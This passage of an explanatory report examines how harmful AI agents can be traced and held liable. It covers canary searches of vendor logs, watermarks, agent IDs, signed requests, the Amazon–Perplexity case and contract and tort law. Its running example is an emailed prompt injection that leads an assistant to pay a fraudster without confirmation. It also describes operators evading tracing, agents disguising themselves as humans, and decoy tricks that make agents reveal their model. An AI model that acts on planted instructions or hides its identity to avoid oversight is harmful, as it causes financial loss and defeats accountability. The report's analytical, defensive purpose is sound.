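A more cautious operator could make the agent ignore any message that contains enough of the listed signals to match. This would prevent a match, but the signals are common by design. At the strictest settings that Chocron and colleagues report, the agent would discard 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of ordinary web pages and 43% of ordinary hacking sessions. A support agent that ignored 84% of its customers would be useless, but a fraudster who can write to another thousand offices for almost nothing might accept the loss.

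### One guilty session among 10,000

A false-match rate of 1.5% seems low until a vendor applies it to everyone who was using the model at the time. Assume that the window contains 10,000 innocent sessions and the fraudster's. The 3-of-5 rule would then produce about

0.015 × 10,000 = 150

innocent matches. The fraudster's session has a 96.4% chance of being on the list, so the chance that any one match, picked without looking at it further, is the right one is roughly

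0.964 / (0.964 + 150) ≈ 0.6%

A stricter rule helps, but not enough to identify anyone. Requiring at least six of nine signals to match lowers the false-match rate to 0.20%, which still leaves about 20 false matches. The rule also misses 21% of the sessions it should find.

| Search | Right session found | Innocent matches in 10,000 | Chance that one match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 150 | 0.6% |
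| Conversations, 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 20 | 3.8% |
| Hacking tests, 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 360 | 0.3% |
| Web pages, 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 1,060 | 0.1% |
| Web pages, 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 23 | 3.2% |

The assumption of 10,000 sessions may favor the protocol. In late 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. One session per user per week, spread evenly, would be nearly 80,000 new sessions a minute. A vendor could leave out ordinary chats and search only the connections that agents use, but a large one could still have far more than 10,000 sessions to check.

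A stricter threshold protects more innocent customers, but it also makes hiding easier. Chocron and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a search fails when an operator removes a fixed set of signals without knowing which ones the authority chose. By that formula, if the operator could perfectly remove half of the 30 writing habits and the classifier made no other mistakes, the 3-of-5 search would fail 50% of the time and the 6-of-9 search about 79% of the time.

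A list of 20 sessions could still be very useful. The vendor's staff could open them and would probably see quickly which one had been writing to offices about new bank details. Chocron and colleagues describe the result as a set of candidates small enough for an abuse team to review. However, the reviewers would also have to read the conversations of about 20 people who did nothing wrong.

The authority could also send the agent a second reply with a fresh set of signals. If false matches in the two rounds were independent, an average of only about 0.04 innocent sessions would match both times under the 6-of-9 rule, and the right session would have a 62% chance of matching both times. False matches wouldn't be fully independent, because a customer whose correspondents write in an elaborate style would tend to match again, but a second round should still shorten the list.

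All of this assumes that the vendor hosts the agent's model. If it doesn't, every person matched is innocent, so an authority that asks five vendors gets at least four lists of innocent people.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

*AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes a model's fingerprint, which comes from the model's own characteristics, from a watermark, which somebody deliberately embeds in its output. Either can help an investigator work out which model an agent uses, but neither normally identifies the customer.

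Pasquini and colleagues set up decoy services, some of which withheld valuable credentials until an attacking agent named the model it was using. The request had to look like a routine step. In a test with five models, agents correctly named their model in 14 of 15 runs when asked this way, but in none of 30 runs when hidden text simply told them to report it.

Even if an outsider identifies the model an agent uses, the operator could be any of that model's customers. But knowing the model would tell an authority which vendor to ask first, which would spare other vendors' customers from the inquiry. This helps less when the model's weights are public, because many hosting companies may offer the model and anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

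A common kind of watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, and nudges the model towards green ones. A detector with the key checks whether a text contains more green words than chance would produce. If all customers share one key, the watermark shows at most which model wrote the text. Paraphrasing the text can remove the watermark.

A vendor could give each customer a different watermark, which would identify the account that produced a text as well as the model. Chocron and colleagues' conclusion that watermarks can prove the model but not the account is therefore too strong as a general claim. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) defines a scheme with a tracing function that takes a text and returns the user who produced it. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) considers keys that each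 identify a user, a product or a state, including documents that mix text made with several keys.

Per-customer marks would have their own problems in Ana's case. The vendor would have to mark everything its customers generate before anyone complained. Editing could remove too much of the mark from the fraudulent email to trace it. An agent that only clicks buttons or fills in a payment form might leave almost no text to test. Ana's firm would also still need the vendor's help, because only the vendor could look up whose mark it was.

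### Will the vendor look?

Investigators have already asked a vendor to trace text to an account. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known US federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. The administrator of websites that hosted child abuse material told an undercover officer about using ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and responses. The government asked OpenAI for the account behind them, and OpenAI apparently replied with a spreadsheet.

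The prompts and responses worked like an accidental lexical canary. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely because the account had to contain that particular text, including two long responses. The same method might have helped Shambaugh, since a vendor could have searched its models' outputs for the text of MJ Rathbun's blog post. Chocron and colleagues argue that the authority has to send a signal into the agent. That holds for an agent that leaves only network traffic, but if an agent publishes a long and distinctive text, the text is already a signal.

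A search that returns 20 accounts is harder to justify. OpenAI's policy requires a request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". In a later lecture, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that US law requires a warrant for prompts and responses, and that vendors should refuse overbroad requests for everyone who typed a certain thing.

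The US Supreme Court considered a similar kind of search in June 2026. Police had asked Google which phones were near a bank around the time of a robbery. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the court ruled six to three that obtaining one user's location records counted as a search under the Constitution, but left open whether the warrant was valid. The article suggests that the decision may also affect warrants for the names of people who entered particular search terms.

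A semantic canary search would resemble these warrants because it starts with a time and some content instead of a suspect. But the authority wrote the content for one particular agent, and the vendor does not disclose the unmatched sessions. It is unclear how much weight a court would give these differences.

A vendor can also make such searches impossible by changing what it stores. Warrants to identify phones near a crime scene once made up over a quarter of the warrants Google received in the US. Google then moved users' location history onto their own devices, so a warrant to Google for that history would now produce nothing. If a model vendor stopped keeping prompts, as many of its customers would like, the canary protocol would stop working for the same reason.

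Some operators don't use a vendor. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attackers are combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". If an attacker runs an open model on their own machine, no vendor has a log to search, and Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their protocol. If the attacker buys access from a reseller, the canary leads to the reseller's account, or to a customer whose key somebody stole.

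The protocol is therefore most promising for tracing careless operators, who have no reason to hide, and criminals who want the convenience or ability of a hosted model. As an example of the second group, Chocron and colleagues cite a lone attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

### Innocent accounts that really match

Even an exact code can lead to the wrong account. A match shows that a session received the marked text, not that it sent the fraudulent email. Ana might paste the whole exchange into a chatbot and ask whether it is a scam. A company that filters email with a hosted language model might process the authority's reply in the same minute as the fraudster's agent does. Ana's account and the company's would both contain every signal, so no threshold would exclude them. Somebody has to read the session and check whether it also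 produced the messages that Ana's firm received.

Even a correctly identified account may not belong to a wrongdoer. Many employees and programs can share one key, and a prompt injection can make a legitimate agent act against a stranger. Chocron and colleagues recommend that vendors accept requests only from authorised parties, keep auditable records, and review each match before acting on it. They also recommend setting the match threshold according to how much harm a mistake would do.

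That last point matters most for automatic responses. A vendor could reasonably use a 6-of-9 match to preserve about 20 sessions before its logs expire, because this does little harm to the customers. Suspending the same accounts would cut off about 20 innocent customers to stop one fraudster, and about one time in five it would miss the fraudster.

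## Should every agent have to identify itself?

A canary search can start only after an agent has done something suspicious, and it fails if no vendor hosts the agent's model. Many researchers and companies would prefer agents to identify themselves in advance, much as cars carry number plates, but they mean different things by this. An agent might have to announce only that it is an agent, prove which company's product it is, or carry something that leads to a person who will answer for it. The announcement is enough for a shop that wants to keep agents out, but after the fraud, Ana's bank would want to know who is responsible for the agent.

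### What an agent ID would contain

Alan Chan and others proposed IDs for AI systems in 2024. In the fuller version in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), each agent instance has its own ID, because two copies of one product can have different users and behave differently. The ID contains at least a unique identifier, with cryptographic protection against forgery, and it can link to other information. An ID for the assistant in Ana's browser might look like this:

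| Part | Possible content | Who might vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code for this one copy of the assistant | The assistant's vendor |
| System card | A description of the model and its known limits | The vendor |
| Certificates | It can read mail and make payments; it asks before each payment | An outside auditor |
| Bound identity | Ana's firm, shown only to authorised parties | An identity provider |

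An access token from Ana's bank works only at that bank, so it can't connect what the assistant did there with what it did at a shop. An ID could make that connection, link a sub-agent to the assistant that created it, and let a service suspend one misbehaving copy without cutting off the product's other users.

The certificates are only as reliable as their issuers. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

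The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes "traceable identity" among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principle calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and for credentials that have a limited scope, expire, and can't be transferred between agents. Developers would build the system that issues the credentials. Deployers would manage them and recheck an agent when its model changes. Cloud companies would tie each credential to the environment where the agent runs, so that a stolen credential wouldn't work elsewhere.

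These recommendations are not binding. In a 2026 guide, the Cyberspace Administration of China called for a more centralised approach, with a national-style registry where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

### How a signed request works

Signed web requests are a simpler form of identification that some companies already use. OpenAI signs every request that its ChatGPT agent sends, using an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, recognises signed agents through Web Bot Auth, a scheme based on the same standard.

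Suppose Ana uses a version of her assistant that runs on its vendor's servers, and she sends it to buy printer paper from shop.example:

1. The vendor creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key on its servers and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website, assistant.example.
2. When the assistant requests a page from the shop, the vendor's software adds the address of its website, the time, an expiry time and a short code for the key.
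3. The software signs these details, along with the shop's name, using the private key.
4. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key from assistant.example and checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. The shop decides what this agent may do. It might let the assistant browse but ask Ana to complete the purchase.

The added lines would look roughly like this:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://assistant.example"
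Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796133780;expires=1796133840;
    keyid="[code for the key]";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:[the signature]:
```

Here "@authority" stands for the shop's name, so a signature made for one shop is useless at another. In this minimal form, the signature doesn't cover the page or the order, so someone who copied it could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired a minute later. The vendor can prevent this by signing more of the request or adding a number that the shop will accept only once.

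The older method is the user-agent string, a line of text in which a program names itself, but any program can write "ChatGPT" there. DataDome's *ai agent identity crisis* recommends stronger checks, including signatures and published lists of the network addresses an agent uses.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with access to the vendor's private key. It doesn't show that Ana sent the assistant, and if every customer's assistant uses the same key, it doesn't show which copy is visiting. The shop would have to ask the vendor about both. Signing is also harder for an assistant that runs on the user's own computer, because the user could extract a key stored there and sign anything with it. The vendor could give each copy its own key, but then the shop could recognise Ana's assistant whenever it returned.

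### How many agents identify themselves

Few agents offered this kind of proof at the end of 2025. In a study of 30 prominent agents by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented default for telling websites and other services that they were dealing with an AI. Website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and content scrapers apart, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

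The researchers read public documents and didn't test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. But at least six agents used techniques that make their browsing look human.

More recent counts come from companies that sell protection against bots. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports Arkose Labs' finding that, in the third quarter of 2026, 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose itself judged legitimate offered no verified information about the agent or the party behind it. That 97.7% would include an agent that truthfully gave its name without proof. DataDome reports that 80% of agents rely on user-agent strings instead of stronger methods, but neither figure measures how many agents were hiding their identity.

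Arkose classed 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate. If that is right, about 756 of every 1,000 agent visits are legitimate but come without verified disclosure. A shop that required verified disclosure today would turn away nearly all the agents its customers send.

### Amazon and the unannounced shoppers

Amazon has taken the AI company Perplexity to court over an agent that didn't identify itself. The agent is an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in its store. Perplexity then chose not to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon detect when a customer had activated the assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

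Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The appeals court suspended the order, then cancelled it on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026).

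The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed them. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

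The judges didn't need to decide whether an agent has to identify itself. Smith, who wrote the opinion, called the missing user-agent string the core of the dispute but limited the holding to "access" on the facts presented. The opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin,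 2026).

That weekend Amazon had also started blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords, which go into secure storage. An Amazon spokesperson said that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a store's decision not to take part. Those are separate demands, because a court or legislature could require agents to identify themselves without also letting every shop refuse them.

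Amazon recognised Muse well enough to show its users a warning, so a large company can detect at least some unannounced agents. But detection takes more work than a small shop could do. In the Perplexity case, Amazon presented evidence that its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

### Who pays for identification

Identifying an agent can expose the person behind it. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing what they told an agent to find. The instructions might mention a medical condition, a budget, and a job interview that the person is hiding from their employer. If the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, websites can combine their records of its errands. One delivery address is then enough to link all of those records to the user, even if the agent never gives the user's name.

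Chan and colleagues acknowledge that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. They also warn that attackers could use IDs to choose targets. If someone leaked a log showing that an assistant pays invoices every Friday after reading a particular supplier's website, a fraudster would know which assistant to attack and where to put the false bank details. A thief could also steal the ID and use it, leaving an innocent user's identifier in the log.

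An identification rule could also favour well-known companies. eCommerceNews reports on a D3 Research survey of websites' AI policies, many of which name specific companies' agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which acts for individual users, appeared in 642 policies, Perplexity's equivalent in 305 and Anthropic's in 280. A site that admits only the agents on its list may refuse a startup's agent even if it identifies itself correctly.

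A well-known agent that identifies itself can also be blocked. Of the 1,508 sites with a deliberate AI policy, almost a third blocked a shopping agent. Shops may have commercial reasons for blocking them. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and it complains that outside agents bypass the personalised product suggestions on its pages. A developer might reasonably expect to lose customers if its agent identifies itself.

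Finally, an identification rule doesn't work on agents whose operators ignore it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share, which also shows where a rule could work. A company that runs all the agents in a system can give each one an ID and shut out any others. Companies that share a marketplace can agree to do the same. The open internet has no central authority, and the necessary controls are increasingly beyond any one organisation's reach. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

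The fraudster who wrote to Ana's firm would not register an agent. Refusing unregistered agents is difficult because an agent that doesn't identify itself looks like a person. The shop would need a way to tell them apart, and Chan and colleagues describe CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, as unreliable. A strict rule for agents could therefore lead websites to make every visitor prove they are human.

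### Proving a fact without giving a name

Supporters of identification can partly answer the privacy objection by pointing out that an agent can be linked to a person without revealing that person to everyone. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only when needed, as an internet provider might identify a subscriber in a criminal investigation. A shop dealing with the agent would see a code and a guarantee that the intermediary knows who is responsible.

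This protects Ana from a curious shop but not from the intermediary. A company that knew who was behind millions of agents would attract thieves, and governments might want more access than they should have. Chan and colleagues leave open who could request a name and on what grounds. If the intermediary released names to anyone who complained, Ana would gain little, but if it required a court order, an investigator might wait weeks.

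An agent could also prove that a real person is responsible for it without anyone being able to look up the name. Cryptographers have designed credentials that work roughly like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks Ana's identity once and signs a credential tied to a secret number *s*, which only her device knows.
2. When her assistant visits a shop, her device computes a pseudonym from the secret and the shop's name:

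   p = H(s, shop)

H is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The device then sends *p* with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that *p* comes from a properly signed credential without revealing the secret or which credential it was.

The shop sees the same pseudonym every time, so it can ban Ana if her assistant misbehaves. Another shop sees a different pseudonym, so the two can't combine their records by comparing pseudonyms. If the issuer gives each person only one credential, Ana can't evade the ban with a new pseudonym. Human visitors could use the same proof, which would make it less intrusive to ask them to prove they are human.

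But a person can lend or sell a credential, and the pseudonym doesn't show which software is acting. The shop also can't use it to recover any money, because not even a court could turn *p* into a name, so a service that might have to sue someone would need the intermediary. The two methods can work together if the device also sends Ana's name encrypted, with a proof that the intermediary could decrypt it.

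If the assistant used a new ID at each site, a leaked log would reveal less about its habits, which would make targeting harder. However, investigators could no longer connect harm at several sites to one agent, and making that connection is one of the main reasons for having IDs.

The objection about large platforms is harder to answer technically. Any developer can publish a key on its own website, so a startup doesn't need a central registry's permission to use Web Bot Auth. But a shop can verify the startup's signature and still refuse its agent, unless the shop's right to refuse is limited.

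Websites could also encourage agents to identify themselves by offering better service to those that do. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, with simpler pages and higher request limits. They warned in 2025 that these channels might be attractive only while agents struggled with websites made for people. The channels have probably become less attractive since then, though faster access would still be useful.

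How much identification is reasonable depends on what the agent is doing. Flanagan points out that settling liability, blocking malicious traffic and giving agents a more efficient service each require different information, and some of these purposes may not require identification at all. For Ana's assistant, the differences might look like this:

| Errand | What the service needs to know | What would be enough |
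|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | Whether the agent sends too many requests | A limit on requests, or the vendor's signature |
| Review a product | Whether one person is posing as many | A one-per-person pseudonym |
| Buy printer paper | Whether the payment is good and who will handle a dispute | The vendor's signature and ordinary payment details |
| Pay 8,400 from Ana's bank account | Who authorised it and which agent is acting | A delegation token that names both |

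Requiring agents to identify themselves is easiest to justify at the bank. The bank already knows Ana, so identifying her assistant would reveal little more about her. It can also refuse payments from agents without the right token, although an assistant using her session could still pass as her. Requiring identification to read public pages would create a record of what millions of people look up, and the agents most worth tracing could still avoid it by posing as people.

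## Who answers for the action in law?

If nobody finds out who wrote the email that fooled Ana's assistant, then Ana's firm, its bank or the assistant's vendor has to bear the loss of the 8,400. A court can choose among them without working out why the model acted on the email. Under contract law, the court mostly considers whose action the payment was, so that people who deal with a machine know whom they are dealing with. Under tort law, which compensates people for harm, it usually considers who should have prevented the harm. A court could therefore hold different parties responsible for the same payment, depending on which law it applies.

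### The agent as a tool

The main American rules on contracts made by software are older than language models. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one. The drafters' examples were an online bookshop taking orders and a carmaker's computer reordering parts, but Ana's assistant fits the definition too.

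Section 9 of the Act attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person". The official comments say that a person's acts include those of an authorised employee and those of an electronic agent, which the comments describe as a tool. They add that the rule prevents a record from being attributed to a machine instead of the person operating or programming it. Under section 14, which West Virginia has enacted as *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind their users in this way.

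So if the assistant orders printer paper while Ana is in her meeting, her firm owes the shop for it. The shop has to show that the assistant was acting for the firm, but not that Ana chose the paper.

The fraudulent payment is harder. For a business account, a separate set of banking rules, mainly Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, would determine whether the firm or the bank bears the loss. Those rules depend largely on whether the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. But a court may still have to decide whether the instruction was Ana's act, and Section 9 allows any kind of evidence on that point. Ana could claim forgery or hacking, and the bank could answer with its login records. Here the login was genuine and the assistant was hers, so the court would have to decide whether the email was more like a hacker taking over her computer or a con artist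 fooling her clerk. The second seems closer, so the instruction would probably still be attributable to Ana.

The Act also has a rule for errors, which protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's agent. If Ana orders 1,000 reams of paper instead of 100 from a shop's website, and the site gives her no chance to correct the mistake, she can escape the order. She has to report the error promptly, follow the shop's reasonable instructions for returning the paper, and not have benefited from it. The rule doesn't help her if her own AI assistant orders 1,000 reams by mistake. The Act's comments treat that as a system error and leave it mostly to the contract and the general law of mistake.

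Calling an agent a tool made sense when it could act only within its preset programming. The commissioners expected this to change. They wrote in their comments that future agents might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to decide how to interpret the definition in that case.

### The person who uses the system

The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the official guide that earlier texts assumed the parties programmed or operated their own systems, while the Model Law also covers systems that a third party runs and the parties barely control. It has no force until a country enacts it.

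Article 7 attributes an automated system's action in this order:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

An action can still be attributed to the user when its outcome was unexpected. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade. For the invoice payment, these factors point to Ana, acting for her firm. The vendor ran the software but wasn't using it to pay the firm's suppliers. Ana doesn't have to know about each operation, so it doesn't matter that she had never heard of the sub-agent.

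"Attribution" has a narrower meaning here than in security engineering. According to the guide, Article 7 links a system's output to a person rather than to the system. The article doesn't cover how to verify who sent a message or who is liable. A court could therefore attribute the payment to Ana's firm and still let the firm recover the money from the vendor under another law.

Countries can also enact an optional Article 8 on unexpected actions. It prevents the other party to a contract from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

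- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The guide says this covers third-party interference, which could include a planted email. The fraudster knew that Ana didn't expect the payment, but has already disappeared with the money. Ana would find it harder to use Article 8 against her bank. Messages about changed bank details are a familiar fraud, so a court might say she could have expected one to fool her assistant. The bank had also received an ordinary-looking request in a valid session. A delegation token naming the assistant would have given the bank slightly more reason for doubt, because it would have shown that Ana might not have chosen the account number herself.

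### "The AI did it"

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading in civil cases that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule is in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which a 2025 bill, AB 316, added. A company that builds or uses an agent therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

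The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Its example of an attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

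AB 316 changes little for now. It doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and claimants still have to prove every part of their case. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that an early version would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault.

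Suppose Ana's firm sues the assistant's vendor in California. The vendor can't avoid liability by saying that the assistant decided by itself to pay the wrong account. But it can argue that the fraudster caused the loss, that Ana should have checked the payment, and that nobody could have foreseen what the assistant would do. The last argument is close to the defense the statute forbids. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) warned that AI systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers can't foresee, which makes ordinary liability rules hard to apply. Courts will have to decide when arguing that an AI's behavior was unforeseeable amounts to blaming the AI. In this case the vendor's argument would be weak, because prompt injection is a well-known risk even if nobody could have predicted this particular email.

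The statute also doesn't rank developers, modifiers and users, or say how they should share a loss.

### Giving the agent its own company

Arbel and colleagues argue that making people and companies liable, the approach AB 316 relies on, won't always be enough. They say the law will need two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a human principal, much as "know your customer" rules connect bank transactions to people. Thick identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting units, each with coherent goals.

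Their case for thick identity starts from the limits of human control. The owner of a long-running agent may not know what it is doing, so the threat of suing the owner may not change the agent's behaviour. If the agent pursues goals, though, a penalty that sets those goals back could deter it, whether or not it is conscious. To work, the penalty has to fall on the same agent that did the harm.

This reasoning hardly applies to Ana's sub-agent, which ended after a minute and had nothing to lose. It is aimed at agents that run for months and manage money. For these, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would work as follows:

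1. Identifiable humans own the A-corp, and AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued.
2. The owner gives a digital certificate to an AI manager, which can grant limited permissions to other AIs.
3. The law recognises an action as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate.

A certificate can be traced to an A-corp, and the A-corp to its owners, so thin identity follows directly. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

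Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. Almost any long-term goal requires money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals risks losing these resources, so it has reason to choose its subordinates carefully. A-corps whose managers choose badly should eventually run out of money. Those that survive would behave like single actors, and they would have reason to obey the law because paying damages would reduce their resources.

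Copying is the problem the proposal handles best. Nobody would have to decide whether an assistant and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen, because the law would count only the A-corp they work for. But the certificate is still a credential, and if a thief copies it, the A-corp may have to answer for the thief's contracts.

The problem would be more serious if many A-corps ran on the same model. Suppose the law treats 100 A-corps as separate actors, but their managers share a goal that comes from the model's training. A fine that bankrupts one A-corp might not deter its manager if the other 99 can keep pursuing that goal.

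Shell companies present a simpler problem, because a court can't collect more than a company owns. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* the penalty, *A* the A-corp's assets and *G* what it gains from the harmful act, the penalty deters only when

p × min(F, A) > G

Suppose an A-corp can gain 8,400 by fraud, with a 50% chance of a 50,000 penalty. If it has at least 50,000, its expected loss is 25,000, which is more than it would gain. If it keeps only 2,000 and moves the stolen money elsewhere, its expected loss is 1,000 and the fraud is profitable. Competition wouldn't remove this A-corp either, since it is making money. A law could require minimum assets or insurance, or make owners pay when a company can't afford the penalty. Requiring named human owners would also make it easier to notice someone who repeatedly opens and empties A-corps, unless that person pays others to lend their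 names.

An unregistered agent can avoid the system altogether. The certificate matters for actions that need legal recognition, such as taking out a loan, but the fraudster's agent didn't need one to send an email, and MJ Rathbun didn't need one to publish an attack on Scott Shambaugh. Even a registered A-corp could have its harmful work done without the certificate, and on a literal reading of the rule, the A-corp would not legally have acted. Investigators would again have to compare logs and fingerprints. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and they discuss legal mandates. A mandate could reach the companies that rent out computing power, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone running an open model at home.

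The A-corp is therefore more promising in commercial law than in criminal law. A supplier dealing with one would know whom to sue and might be able to check that it had some money.

### Dividing the loss by who chose what

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) keeps liability with people and companies and looks for the point where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans fit together and each adjusts to the other. Yao uses this theory to find where an apparent collaboration broke down, without claiming that AI systems really share plans with their users, and then matches each kind of breakdown with an existing doctrine of US law.

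| How the person and the agent worked | Closest existing doctrine | Who might bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The person controlled each step | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| The person set the goal and the agent chose the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, and the user if they knowingly gave broad authority |
| The agent advised and the person acted | Professional reliance on an expert | The person who failed to check, or the developer if the system hid its uncertainty |
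| The agent replaced the person's goal with another | An employee's "frolic" outside the job | The developer |

One of Yao's cases resembles Ana's. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, but eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Under Article 7 of the Model Law, a court would probably attribute the agreement to Heyneman, since he was using the agent to get into the event. Yao's approach might still let him recover from the developer if the agent had no spending limit and didn't have to ask before committing him to a large payment.

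To decide which row of the table applies, Yao proposes four questions that a court could answer from the agent's log. For Ana's payment, the answers would be:

1. **Did a person set a goal?** Yes, Ana asked the assistant to pay the open invoices.
2. **Do the agent's stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?** Yes, it looked for an account number and used the one it found.
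3. **Was the step within its permissions?** Yes, her session allowed payments to anyone.
4. **Did it take a high-risk step without confirmation?** Yes, the payment was large and hard to reverse.

These answers put the case in the second row. The vendor might be liable for letting the assistant make such a payment without asking. If Ana had knowingly switched off a clear approval step, she might share the fault. Yao says that even such an informed choice doesn't excuse a design that gives an agent unlimited freedom to take legally serious actions.

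The comparison with contractors is imperfect because a human contractor who uses careless methods is normally liable for them, while an AI agent has no money. Yao therefore transfers the loss to the developer. This is reasonable because the developer can add spending limits more easily than most users can, but it is a policy choice that the old doctrine doesn't require.

Another difficulty is that the second question can rely on the agent's own account of its subgoals. The log may show using the fraudster's account number as a sensible step towards paying the printer, because the assistant had accepted the number as genuine. None of Yao's four cases involves a stranger planting instructions, and none of the four questions covers that possibility. A court would need to trace the email separately before it could take the fraudster's share of the blame into account.

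Yao acknowledges that the framework is based on US law and that nobody has yet tested it against court decisions or users' behaviour. Users might also get used to confirmation requests, as Anthropic's paid testers apparently did.

This approach depends much less on the agent's identity than the A-corp does. A court needs the log of one task and a company that can pay, so it doesn't matter whether the agent still exists. The approach works poorly when an anonymous operator runs an open model and keeps no log. Yao accepts that when evidence is missing or the responsible party can't pay, insurance or strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, may compensate victims better.

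### Failing to prevent the harm

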